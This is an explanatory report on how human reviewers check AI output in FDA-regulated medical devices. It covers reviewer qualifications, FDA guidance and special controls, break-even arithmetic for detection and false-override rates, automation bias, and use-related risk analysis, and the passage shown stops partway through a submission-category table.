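# Human reviewers of AI output in medical products: qualifications, information, workload and testing

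## What a human reviewer of AI output is meant to do

In human review of AI output, a person, called the reviewer, checks what medical software has produced before it affects a patient or a product. When the reviewer interprets, accepts or changes the output before it takes effect, the arrangement has a "human in the loop." A radiologist who examines a spot that the software marked on a scan is a reviewer, and so is a physician who reads and signs a report that the software drafted. Manufacturers rely on this check because AI software makes mistakes, and a device may still be acceptable if someone reliably catches them. How reliably reviewers do so varies a great deal with who they are and the conditions they work in.

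### Medical products and the rules that govern them

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical products in the United States. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence & Medical Products* (2024) uses the term "medical products" for drugs, biological products, devices (including software) and combinations of them. AI may help a company develop or manufacture a drug, but the finished drug generally contains no AI. A medical device, however, may itself run on AI, so the AI's errors can reach the clinic directly.

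FDA has authorized roughly 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices are in the middle class. They usually reach the market after the manufacturer shows that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale. Congress excluded some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's care, from FDA's authority. One of several conditions for this exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so whether FDA regulates a product depends partly on whether a human can check its output.

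FDA regulations and FDA guidances differ in legal force. A regulation can contain provisions that FDA enforces as law, as the Code of Federal Regulations' *Food and Drug Administration regulations, recommendations, and agreements* (2016) explains. For example, the quality management rules require manufacturers of certain finished devices to validate their designs. A guidance describes how FDA currently interprets the law. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019), it does not bind the public or FDA, and a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the statutes and regulations. FDA cannot use the word "must" in a guidance unless it is describing a legal requirement.

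Much of what FDA has written about the people who check AI output is guidance. Guidance is nonbinding, but FDA employees may depart from it only with a justification and a supervisor's agreement. FDA normally publishes a draft of any important guidance, takes comments and then issues a final version. Drafts carry less weight than final versions, and one of the main texts, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), came out as a draft for comment.

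### Where the reviewer stands

A reviewer's job depends on when they see the AI output. In one arrangement, the reviewer forms a judgment first, as when a radiologist studies a mammogram and records an opinion before switching on the software's marks. This takes longer, because the radiologist goes over the same images twice, but it gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with the output.

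Other devices show the AI's output from the start. During a colonoscopy, for example, software can draw a box around a suspected polyp on the live video while the physician steers the instrument. This makes the work faster, but the physician never assesses the bowel without the boxes and has to notice any polyp the software misses without its help.

Software can also sort the reviewer's list of cases. For example, a program may move head scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan, so a wrong ranking need not lead to a wrong diagnosis. But a patient whose bleed the software missed waits longer, because the scan sits near the bottom of the queue and even a skilled radiologist cannot discover the mistake before reaching it.

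Finally, the reviewer may sign a draft that the AI has written. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes two products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, that draft preliminary findings from chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. In 2026 FDA gave each a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review but does not permit a company to sell the device. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not identify any generative AI device that FDA had authorized. Checking a draft is a broader task than checking a mark on an image, because the radiologist has to verify each statement and notice what the draft leaves out.

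All of these differ from a device that acts without review. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices, FDA considers ranking them partly by autonomy. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the scale could run from devices that only provide information, such as a health risk score, to devices that prescribe medication or initiate a set of clinical orders on their own. The National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither draft guidance nor policy. With a fully autonomous device, patients face the software's own error rate, unless the manufacturer builds in other safeguards. The same is true, in effect, of a device whose nominal reviewer approves everything, because its outputs reach patients unchanged.

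### Qualified and equipped

A review is more than a formality only if the reviewer is both *qualified* and *equipped*. A qualified reviewer knows enough to recognize a wrong output, can apply that knowledge to the case at hand, and practices regularly enough to keep the skill. An equipped reviewer has information to check the output against, time to check it, and the authority to disagree.

A reviewer must be both qualified and well equipped, and a failure of one needs a different remedy from a failure of the other. An experienced radiologist who has twenty seconds for each scan is qualified but poorly equipped, and further training would change little. A first-year trainee with the full patient record and a free afternoon is well equipped but may not know what an early tumor looks like, and a better screen would not teach them this. The distinction also matters because a hospital can easily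 document reviewers' credentials without examining their working conditions.

FDA's advice touches on both problems, though not under these two headings. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) lists situations that make the use of a device hazardous. They include tasks that demand more perceptual or cognitive ability than the user has (a gap in qualification) and surroundings that impair abilities the user does have (a gap in equipment). In its 2025 draft on AI devices, FDA also asks manufacturers to describe the training of the people who will interpret the output and encourages designs that present important information at the right time and in the right place.

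The boundary is not always clear. FDA's term "user interface" covers everything through which a person and a device interact, including training, displays, alarms and labeling. A company that writes a better training course is therefore changing the interface, in FDA's vocabulary, even though the purpose is to make the reviewer better qualified. Authority raises a different difficulty because it depends largely on the hospital. A manufacturer can put an "override" button on the screen, but it has much less control over whether a junior doctor who presses the button three times in a morning has to explain this to a supervisor.

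### When a reviewer lowers the error rate

It is tempting to assume that a second look can only help. But a reviewer who changes a correct output has created an error that would not otherwise exist, so the value of a review depends on two rates. The *detection rate*, *d*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer catches. The *false override rate*, *f*, is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Let *e* be the share of cases in which the AI errs. If the reviewer puts right every error that he or she catches, the share of cases that are still wrong after review is

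*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The left-hand term counts the AI errors that slip past the reviewer, and the right-hand term counts the errors that the reviewer adds.

If a device errs in 5% of cases, 10,000 outputs will include 500 wrong ones and 9,500 correct ones. A reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of the correct outputs adds 190 errors. If the reviewer detects 60% of the device's errors, 200 of them remain, and the total is 390 wrong results, or 3.9%. If the reviewer detects only 30%, 350 remain and the total is 540, or 5.4%, which is higher than the 5% error rate with no reviewer.

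The reviewer breaks even when he or she catches as many errors as he or she adds, that is, when *ed* = (1 − *e*)*f*. In this example, the reviewer must catch 190 of the 500 errors, a detection rate of 38%. The break-even detection rate changes sharply with the device's error rate, as the following figures show for the same false override rate of 2%.

| AI error rate | AI errors per 10,000 outputs | Errors the reviewer adds | Break-even detection rate |
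|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| 5% | 500 | 190 | 38% |
| 2% | 200 | 196 | 98% |
| 1% | 100 | 198 | out of reach |

At an AI error rate of 1%, even a reviewer who caught every error would leave more wrong results than the device alone, because the reviewer would also change some correct results to wrong ones. A reviewer who was clearly worth having beside a mediocre device may therefore add more errors than they remove once the manufacturer improves the device, even if they work the same way as before.

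The formula is a simplification, and several of the things it leaves out could reverse its result. Most importantly, it treats all errors as equally harmful. Suppose that each AI error the reviewer misses does ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer adds. This might be the case if the device's typical mistake is to miss a cancer and the reviewer's is to order an unnecessary follow-up scan. The break-even detection rate in the 5% example then drops from 38% to 3.8%, and the reviewer who catches only 30% of errors is well worth having. If the reviewer's typical mistake is instead to dismiss a cancer that the device had found, the added errors do more harm than the missed ones, and the break-even rate rises above 38%.

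The formula also assumes that reviewers correct every error they catch, but a reviewer may rightly distrust an output and then replace it with another wrong answer. It classes each output as right or wrong, which suits a yes-or-no finding better than a drafted report with a dozen statements. It treats *d* and *f* as independent of each other and of the case, but a more suspicious reviewer is likely to raise both (rejecting every output would give a perfect detection rate), and the cases the software gets wrong may also be hard for people. The formula leaves out delay and staff time. It also compares the reviewed device only with the device working alone, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the device would also want to know how well its clinicians do without it.

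### Human factors and the problem of monitoring

Detection and false override rates depend on how people behave when they use the device, so they do not appear on a product specification. Human factors engineering deals with this behavior by applying knowledge of human abilities and limitations to the design of devices and tasks. FDA's *Human Factors and Medical Devices* breaks device use into steps in which people perceive information from the device, interpret it and decide what to do, and then operate the controls. A review can go wrong at each step. The reviewer may miss a mark, misjudge it, or judge it correctly but accept the wrong output by misclicking.

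FDA issued a revised version of its main human factors guidance in August 2026. Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, reports that the revision updated definitions and documentation advice but left the process largely unchanged. In its 2016 text, FDA noted that the probability of a use error is very difficult to determine, and that many use errors are discovered only when someone observes simulated use of the device. For the formula above, this means that a detection rate the manufacturer has assumed rather than measured deserves little confidence.

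There are also older reasons to expect the rate to be low. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over routine control. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave people an arbitrary collection of tasks, including monitoring the automation, which people are poorly suited to do. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not solve the problem, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A reviewer could similarly sign a drafted report without noticing what it says.

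Bainbridge also argued that the operator may lack the competence to check the computer. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's reasoning in real time and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If human judgment was inadequate for those decisions, Bainbridge concluded, the monitor "has been given an impossible task." Skills also fade without use. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. For complex processes, she wrote, operators need either special training or special displays to know what correct behavior looks like, which is close to the distinction between a qualified and an equipped reviewer.

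The specific half-hour limit probably does not apply to medicine, because a radiologist working through a list of scans is making one judgment after another rather than watching a dial that hardly moves. The problem of rare errors does apply. If a device errs in 5% of cases, agreeing with it is right 19 times out of 20, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other available evidence contradicts it. The argument that the reviewer's task is impossible seems strongest for outputs such as a risk score, where the reviewer may have nothing visible to compare with the result. It is weaker where the reviewer can look at the same image as the software and see whether there is a fracture.

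Together, the arithmetic and Bainbridge's argument imply that as the AI's error rate falls, a reviewer must detect a larger share of the errors to be justified, yet sees fewer of them to learn from. Bainbridge anticipated something similar when she suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Her account focuses on what people do badly, an emphasis that a more recent paper criticizes across the field. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that specialists tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, although few of their own solutions would work without it. This also applies to reviewers. A physician who departs from the output because it does not fit the patient's history uses the same freedom that produces false overrides, so a hospital that eliminates those overrides may also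 stop physicians from catching the AI's errors.

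## How a device's authorization defines its reviewer

When a manufacturer asks FDA to authorize an AI-enabled device, it describes both the software and the people who will use the device. If the device relies on a reviewer, FDA learns from this description what kind of person will check the output and judges the device's safety on that basis. The same chest X-ray program may be safe when an experienced radiologist uses it but unsafe when a trainee does.

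### What the manufacturer tells FDA about the reviewer

FDA's most detailed advice on defining a device's reviewer is in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. FDA recommends that the "device description" in a manufacturer's application describe the intended users, their characteristics, and the level and type of training they already have or will receive. FDA counts as users the people who interpret the output, as well as technicians, patients, caregivers, and the administrators who decide how a hospital deploys the device.

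The manufacturer should also list, "when relevant," the qualifications or clinical role of the people who interpret the output. These seem relevant to any device with a human in the loop.

The description of a device's intended user can change who reviews its output. A company whose software marks possible lung nodules on chest X-rays could describe the intended user as a radiologist or, more broadly, as a physician. The broader description would also cover an emergency doctor who looks at the X-ray at night, before any radiologist has seen it. This doctor probably has less practice in telling a nodule from a blood vessel, so testing only radiologists would provide little evidence of how well the doctor catches the software's mistakes.

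FDA also recommends that the manufacturer explain where the device fits into clinical work, including what prompts its use, how clinicians will use the output, and how much the device automates compared with the current standard of care. In the lung nodule example, a radiologist currently searches the whole X-ray without help. If the software shows its marks only after the radiologist has recorded an opinion, the radiologist still does that search and then reviews the marks. Another product could use the same algorithm to remove X-rays it considers normal from the radiologist's list, and nobody would check those X-rays.

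Hospitals can often adjust a device after they buy it, which may change the reviewer's job. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 X-rays show a nodule. At a sensitive setting, the software marks 45 of them, along with 200 harmless spots. At a stricter setting, it marks 38 nodules and only 60 harmless spots. The stricter setting spares the radiologist 140 false marks but leaves 12 nodules to find without help, rather than 5. A radiologist who does not know which setting is active cannot tell how much to trust an unmarked image.

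In its draft, FDA recommends that the manufacturer describe who may change settings such as alert thresholds, what qualifications they need, and how users can tell which settings are active. The manufacturer should also explain whether a setting applies to one patient, one hospital or a whole hospital network, and how the settings might affect users' decisions. If a device needs regular calibration, it should explain how users can recognize that the calibration is wrong.

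As of early October 2026, FDA had not finalized the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the "B-list" of documents that FDA's device center publishes if resources permit. The center's director, Michelle Tarver, said in April 2026 that FDA was going through the comments on the draft, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version has since moved up to the top priorities for fiscal year 2027.

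Even the final version will be nonbinding, so a company breaks no rule by describing its reviewer vaguely, although FDA can ask for more information before deciding on the application. The regulations for particular types of device impose firmer obligations.

### Special controls

All devices are subject to general controls, which include registration with FDA and adverse event reporting. For many devices in class II, the middle risk class, FDA adds *special controls*, which are binding conditions that it writes into the regulation for a particular type of device. They can require, for example, certain tests or certain information in the labeling.

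FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) covers software that directs a clinician's attention to possible abnormalities on mammograms, breast ultrasounds, chest X-rays and dental X-rays. FDA had regulated these products for nearly 20 years in class III, which requires premarket approval. It moved them to class II after concluding that special controls, together with general controls, would give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. A company must still show that a new product meets the special controls before selling it. These controls include a description of the intended user, so that description is part of FDA's justification for the lighter review.

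Radiology software falls into several device types, depending on what the output is for. When a commenter asked FDA about three hypothetical products, the agency sorted them as follows:

- Software that marks regions of an image while the clinician reads it is likely a medical image analyzer (21 CFR 892.2070).
- Software that gives a quantitative measure of disease risk is likely diagnostic software (892.2060).
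- Software that suggests which cases to read first is likely triage software (892.2080).

The regulations also include a device type for software that combines detection and diagnosis (892.2090). FDA's *Product Classification* describes one such product as an aid to the "detection, localization, and characterization of lesions suspicious for cancer."

The reviewer has different things to check with each type. With an image analyzer, the radiologist must decide whether each mark shows a real abnormality and search the rest of the image for anything the software missed. With diagnostic software, the radiologist may already be looking at the lesion and must decide whether the software characterized it correctly. Combined software requires both judgments, and an error in detection can carry over into characterization, because the software will not characterize a lesion it has not found. With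 triage software, the radiologist still makes the finding, but the software's ranking affects how soon.

The special controls for diagnostic software and for image analyzers are similar but differ in their provisions about the reviewer. The comparison below draws on FDA's 2020 order and the current regulation for diagnostic software, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*.

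| | Diagnostic software (892.2060) | Image analyzers (892.2070) |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | The clinical user makes the diagnosis and decides on the patient's care | The device does not replace review by a qualified radiologist |
| Intended user | Labeling must describe the user in detail | Labeling must describe the user in detail |
| User training | Labeling must describe "recommended user training" | Labeling must describe training "that addresses appropriate reading protocols for the device" |
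| Reading protocol | Labeling must describe it in detail | Labeling must describe it in detail |
| Evidence about reviewers | Tests must show that the device improves reader performance | Tests must show that the device improves reader performance |

Neither regulation sets a minimum amount of training, requires users to pass a test, or defines a "qualified" radiologist. The manufacturer fills in these details, subject to FDA's review. The rule for image analyzers is somewhat more demanding because the training has to cover the reading protocol, which is how the clinician is to read images with the device. For diagnostic software, a manufacturer could apparently recommend a course only on the software's menus and still meet the wording of the training requirement.

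The reading protocol can determine whether the reviewer forms an independent opinion. If a company tested its software on radiologists who turned on the marks only after a first look, the results may not hold for a hospital where the marks appear from the start. Both regulations require evidence that the device improves reader performance "when used in accordance with the instructions for use." A hospital that changes the reading order is no longer using the device in the way the evidence supports.

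Both regulations are much more specific about the cases in a test than about the readers. The test must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different equipment, to estimate the device's performance in each group. Neither regulation has a comparable requirement for readers with different levels of experience. A company could therefore test its product with specialists in breast imaging and sell it to hospitals where general radiologists read the mammograms. FDA may well object during its review, particularly if the label lists general radiologists as intended users, but the special controls do not specify how closely the test readers must match the intended users.

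For image analyzers, the rule also lists standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies (experiments in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the device) as possible forms of performance testing, "as applicable." This seems to allow some products to reach the market without a new experiment on clinicians. That may be reasonable when a product closely resembles one whose effect on radiologists is already known, but the resemblance is a weaker basis for estimating how often reviewers will catch the new product's errors, because two equally accurate programs can make different mistakes.

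In 2026 FDA rejected a petition to partially exempt several kinds of radiology software from premarket notification, the submission a manufacturer makes before a device goes on sale, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The petition covered diagnostic software, image analyzers and triage software, among others. An exempt manufacturer would still have had to follow the special controls, but FDA would have lost its usual chance to examine the description of the reviewer, and the evidence behind it, before the device reached hospitals.

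### When two people share the work

The description of users becomes more complicated when one person operates the device and another interprets the result. The regulations include a device type for systems that guide how someone takes images, in addition to software that reads them. eCFR's *Diagnostic Devices* lists this type as the "radiological acquisition and/or optimization guidance system" (892.2100).

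Suppose such a system tells a nurse how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart, and a cardiologist interprets the pictures later. The nurse needs to follow the instructions and recognize when they are not working. The cardiologist needs to recognize heart disease and tell whether the pictures are good enough to interpret. If the software accepts a blurry picture, the cardiologist may notice and ask for another scan. But if it guides the nurse to a clear picture that leaves out the diseased part of the heart, the cardiologist cannot examine that part and may not realize that anything is wrong.

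For this device to be safe, the manufacturer would need to describe the cardiologist's qualifications, what the nurse must be able to do, and who decides whether to repeat the scan. FDA's draft guidance allows for this because it defines users to include technicians as well as the people who interpret the output. If a device has separate applications for different users, FDA also recommends that the manufacturer describe every application and how they connect.

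The same division of labor affects testing. A test with images taken by expert sonographers would show whether cardiologists can read good images, but not whether they can rely on images taken by nurses. To find that out, the manufacturer would have to test nurses with the kind of training the label describes, on a range of patients including those whose hearts are difficult to image.

### Who checks the actual reviewer

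A detailed label does not guarantee that the actual reviewer matches the one it describes. The special controls for image analyzers and diagnostic software specify what the manufacturer must test and include in the labeling. They do not require a hospital to show FDA who reviews the output or to report when the reviewer changes. Image analyzers are prescription devices, so their instructions need not be suitable for laypeople, but prescription status does not determine which clinicians in a hospital may use them.

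The consequences can be serious even if every reviewer is a licensed doctor. Suppose the device from the earlier example, which errs in 5% of cases, is used with reviewers who wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs. If the manufacturer tested it with specialists who caught 60% of its errors, 3.9% of results would be wrong after review. If a hospital gives it to generalists who catch only 30%, 5.4% would be wrong, which is more than without any review. FDA's authorization and the label would be the same for either group of reviewers.

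FDA had a chance to add checks on users when it moved image analyzers into class II. A commenter asked for three more special controls: data collection after the devices went on sale, periodic retraining of clinicians, and a quality assurance process to check that a device keeps performing as expected. The retraining was meant to ensure that clinicians understood the labeling and followed the correct reading protocol.

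FDA declined all three. On retraining, it said it had identified misuse by physicians as a risk and that the labeling requirements would mitigate it, chiefly the requirement to describe the intended user and the training. It agreed that quality assurance checks are helpful but did not want to prescribe them for users, partly because many approaches exist and the existing controls already addressed some of the same issues. It left manufacturers to consider how to evaluate changes in performance over time.

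FDA argued that postmarket data were unnecessary because it had long experience with these products. It had received no medical device reports about them in the previous ten years, and the only recall it had classified concerned a device that a company had distributed without approval. FDA also noted that it could still order postmarket surveillance of class II devices under certain conditions.

This record is reassuring about obvious malfunctions, such as a program that crashes or marks the wrong image, but it is much weaker evidence about failures of review. If the software and the radiologist both miss a cancer, or the radiologist dismisses a correct mark, the hospital may treat the case as the radiologist's mistake and never report the device. Ten years without a report could therefore mean that reviewers were doing well, or that nobody recognized their failures as a problem with the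 device.

FDA's reliance on labeling is more convincing for initial training than for retraining. When a company installs the software, it can teach the hospital's radiologists the reading protocol, and the hospital can learn from the label what the training should cover. But radiologists leave, new ones arrive, and those who stay may start reading the marks first because it is faster. Because the label is written before the device goes on sale, the hospital would have to check for these changes itself, for instance by comparing the list of people who use the software with the label's description of the intended user.

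FDA has even less influence over the clinical decision support software that Congress excluded from its authority. Developers of this software do not need FDA authorization, so the agency has no routine opportunity to ask whether the professionals who use it know enough to review the basis for its recommendations.

People disagree about whether FDA needs more power over devices already in use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in 2024 that FDA identify the changes in law it would need to oversee AI devices as it thinks best. Others consider its existing powers sufficient. With the agency's appropriations for fiscal year 2026, Congress required FDA to report within 90 days on any changes to its authority that it needs to oversee how AI devices perform after deployment and to monitor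 patient safety.

This kind of monitoring could show that the actual reviewer differs from the one described on the label, but only if it records who reviewed the output. Otherwise, a hospital whose results get worse may blame the software when the change was in its staff.

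## How manufacturers analyse the ways a review can fail

Once a manufacturer has decided who will review its device's output, it needs to work out how that person could get the review wrong. FDA recommends a *use-related risk analysis* for this. The manufacturer lists every task users perform, the mistakes they could make, the harm each mistake could cause and the measures that guard against it, then updates the list as the design develops.

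The analysis identifies ways a review can fail but does not estimate how often it will. Engineers normally define risk as the likelihood and severity of harm combined. Because the likelihood of a use error is hard to determine, FDA considers severity more meaningful for deciding which errors a manufacturer needs to eliminate or reduce. The manufacturer still has to measure the detection rate and the false override rate in tests.

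### From users to critical tasks

The manufacturer starts by describing the users, the places where they will use the device and the user interface. FDA's list of relevant user characteristics includes eyesight, memory, emotional state, experience with similar devices and motivation to learn a new one. The setting also affects what a user can see. A radiologist usually reads X-rays on a high-quality screen in a dark room, while an emergency doctor may look at the same image on an ordinary monitor under bright lights and may be unable to see a faint line that is obvious to the radiologist.

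Next, the manufacturer divides the use of the device into tasks, covering what the user must perceive, understand and do. Confirming a finding may take a single click, but the doctor first has to notice the software's mark, look at the right part of the image and decide whether the finding is real. A manufacturer that lists only "confirm the finding" will probably consider the risk of a misclick but not the risk that the doctor misjudges the finding.

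For each task, the manufacturer then asks what users could do wrong. FDA defines a *use error* as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected, leads to a result the user did not expect, is not due solely to device failure, and causes or could cause harm. A reviewer who accepts a wrong output can meet this definition, even though the software made the original mistake, because the manufacturer expected the reviewer to catch it.

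FDA recognizes that some hazards arise from both use and device failure. These are easy to miss when two teams divide the analysis. The software engineers may record a wrong output as a software failure and list "physician review" as the safeguard. If the human factors team studies only the buttons and menus, neither team examines how that review could fail.

The analysis should also include careless reviewers. FDA's list of use-related hazards includes inappropriate habits that a manufacturer anticipated and could have done something about. For example, a manufacturer could have predicted that a doctor who has seen 50 false alarms would dismiss the next one without looking. FDA excludes "abnormal use," such as sabotage or recklessness that no reasonable design could control.

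Finally, the manufacturer marks the *critical tasks*. A task is critical if doing it wrongly or not at all could cause serious harm to the patient or user, including through compromised medical care. FDA's draft guidance *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022) defined serious harm as death or serious injury. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent damage or requires treatment to prevent permanent damage. Frequency is not part of the definition of a critical task, so a task remains critical even if users almost never get it wrong.

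### An example: a possible collapsed lung

Suppose a company develops software that checks emergency department chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. In this condition, air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and a severe case can kill quickly. When the software detects a possible collapse, it flags the X-ray and outlines the area. An emergency doctor must then confirm or dismiss the flag, and remains responsible for reading the X-rays that the software does not flag.

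A hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month, and 20 of them show a collapsed lung. The software flags 18 of these, along with 100 X-rays that show no collapsed lung. A doctor who dismissed all 118 flags without looking would be right on 85% of them, but would miss 18 patients with a collapsed lung.

Part of the company's analysis might look like this:

| Task | Possible error | Possible harm | Control |
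|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the flag (perceiving) | The doctor is busy with another patient and does not see it | Treatment comes too late | The flag stays on the screen until a doctor answers it, and the software pages a second doctor after five minutes |
| Decide whether the outlined area shows a collapsed lung (understanding) | The doctor mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of the lung, as the software did | The patient receives an unnecessary chest tube, which can injure the lung | The doctor can hide the outline, enlarge the image and compare it with an earlier X-ray |
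| Know when the software's results do not apply (understanding) | The doctor relies on the software for a patient who was lying down, although the company tested it only on upright patients | The doctor misses a collapse that the software could not detect | The software identifies the patient's position and gives no result |
| Know what the absence of a flag means (understanding) | The doctor assumes that an X-ray without a flag is normal | One of the two patients whom the software missed goes untreated | The doctor must record an opinion before the software shows any result |
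| Enter the decision (acting) | The doctor clicks "dismiss" instead of "confirm" | A patient with a collapsed lung goes untreated | The buttons are far apart, and the doctor can undo the choice |

All five tasks are critical, because an error in any of them could leave a collapsed lung untreated or lead to an invasive procedure that the patient does not need. The full analysis would also cover less important tasks, such as answering a survey about the software. The format that Fiala and Maiorana (2026) present for FDA in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* also has columns for the severity of the harm, whether the task is critical and how the manufacturer will check that each control works.

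A control that reduces one error can cause another. If doctors must record an opinion before they see the software's result, they are less likely to assume that a patient is healthy because the software raised no flag. But the same rule delays the flag when a patient may need treatment within minutes. The company could show flags immediately and ask for an opinion only when there is no flag. Doctors would soon learn, however, that being asked means the software found nothing.

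### Why a better design is preferable to a warning

The controls in FDA's format fall into three groups: device features such as interlocks and fail-safes, the text and layout of the user interface, and labeling or instructions. Human factors engineers generally prefer them in that order, because a control is more reliable when it depends less on the user's attention and memory.

A company that has not tested its software on patients who were lying down could address this risk in three ways. It could tell doctors about the limitation in a training course, but they would have to remember it months later, and every new doctor would need the course. It could put a notice beside the result, where doctors would see it at the right moment, although a doctor who sees it on every shift may stop reading it. Or it could design the software to recognize the patient's position and withhold the result,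 so that the doctor has no result to misuse. The software may get the position wrong, but the company can test how often that happens before it sells the device. FDA lists less reliance on manuals and less need for training and retraining among the benefits of human factors engineering.

Warnings about the reviewer's own judgment are especially weak. For software that detects lesions in the digestive tract, the regulation requires labeling that warns users "to avoid overreliance on the device" (Innolitics, *21 CFR 876.1520*). A doctor who reads this warning still does not know which outputs to doubt, and one who already trusts the software too much may not think it applies to them.

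A manufacturer can follow the preferred order only up to a point, however. The company can change the design to prevent misuse of results for patients who were lying down, but a doctor still has to tell a skin fold from the edge of a lung because the software cannot do this reliably. An interlock can force the doctor to open the image or wait ten seconds before clicking, but it cannot make the doctor think about what the image shows. The manufacturer has to rely on a clear display and a skilled reviewer for the most important part of the review, so it should not give "physician review" the same weight in its risk analysis as a mechanical safeguard.

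### Tasks that consist of understanding

Many serious use errors with an infusion pump are visible, such as a nurse typing the wrong dose, but a doctor who misunderstands an AI output may still press the right buttons. In its 2025 draft on AI devices, FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider *knowledge tasks*, in which the user has to understand and apply information, alongside other user tasks. In the chest X-ray example, knowing what the absence of a flag means is a knowledge task. Testers could miss a doctor's misunderstanding if they only watched, so they would also need to ask the doctor what the absence of a flag means.

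FDA describes several ways that information can mislead users. They may not realize that a device performs worse for some subtypes of a disease, or they may not understand the logic behind its output. Missing or unclear information can also keep them from noticing that the device is not working as expected. The manufacturer should look for these problems throughout the device's life, including when a hospital installs it. For example, if hospital staff connect the chest X-ray software incorrectly and some images never reach it, doctors may assume that the software found nothing because it didn't flag them.

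The draft also names four conditions that make AI outputs harder to interpret:

- **The user has little training in interpreting model output.** An emergency doctor may know X-rays well but not whether a score of 70 means a 70% chance of a collapsed lung.
- **The situation requires urgent action.** A doctor whose patient is struggling to breathe has little time to question the software.
- **The model has no evident biological mechanism.** The doctor can look for the edge of a collapsed lung, but has nothing similar to look for if software predicts from the same X-ray that the patient will have a heart attack within ten years.
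- **The model changes through updates.** Doctors who have learned from experience which flags to distrust may find that the new version makes different mistakes.

All of these conditions except the lack of a biological mechanism could apply to the chest X-ray software. A manufacturer can use the list to decide which tasks need the most attention, but not to calculate an error rate, because FDA does not estimate how much each condition raises the risk.

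FDA's general human factors guidance focuses on serious harm, but under the draft, a manufacturer of an AI device may need to address any potential risk from misuse, including misinterpretation. If a doctor misreads a result and orders an unnecessary blood test, the harm is probably too small to make the task critical, but the manufacturer may still have to address the error.

In *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, Henry and Forton (2026) of the consultancy Emergo by UL advise manufacturers to consider both overreliance and underreliance on the AI. One control they suggest is to display the AI's confidence and require users to check its work when confidence is low. This helps only if the software tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. If it reports high confidence that a skin fold is a collapsed lung, the doctor sees a reassuring number and is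 not asked to check the finding.

A manufacturer cannot analyse every output its software could produce, and the outputs may change when it updates the model. *Common Q&A from Emergo's Human Factors webinar* (Davis, Forton and Henry, 2026) recommends sorting outputs into categories and choosing representative examples of each, as manufacturers already do with alarms. For the chest X-ray software, the categories might include a large collapse, a small collapse, a false flag, no flag and no result. The company would also ask its developers what changes they expect, such as added confidence scores in a later version, and revisit the categories after updates.

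Even a thorough list of tasks can miss problems that develop slowly. In a guide for manufacturers and evaluators in the journal *NEJM AI*, Mathias and colleagues identify seven human factors risks of AI devices, which TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) summarizes:

- users misunderstand or misinterpret opaque outputs
- users trust the device too much or too little
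- automation bias
- users lose skills
- the technology causes users stress
- hospitals gradually use the device for purposes beyond the intended one ("indication creep")
- changes to the system, or its different operating modes, cause errors

Some of these risks are hard to assign to a single task. A doctor might handle every X-ray correctly in the first month, but search less carefully for collapsed lungs after a year of relying on flags. A hospital might start using the software on children because it worked well on adults. A company that examines the review one X-ray at a time would probably miss both problems.

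The recommendations by Mathias and colleagues include defining which tasks belong to people and which to the system, providing a safe fallback if the system fails, and monitoring how people use it after it goes on sale. They based these on existing standards, regulatory guidelines, the scientific literature and discussions with experts. They plan to test the recommendations in pilot applications but have not yet done so, so their guide is better evidence of what a manufacturer should look for than of which measures work.

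### What the manufacturer sends to FDA

A manufacturer does not always have to send FDA its whole analysis. FDA issued its final guidance on what to include in an application, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), on May 29 and began applying the recommendations on August 1. The notice for the guidance describes it as nonbinding and as a complement to FDA's general human factors guidance. The guidance divides applications into three categories.

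| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A change to a device does not affect how people use it | A conclusion and a high-level summary of the human factors evaluation |
| 2 | The device has no critical tasks, the change does not affect any, or there is good reason not to submit new test data | The above, plus a rationale, a summary of known use problems, and descriptions of the users, uses, environments, training and user interface |
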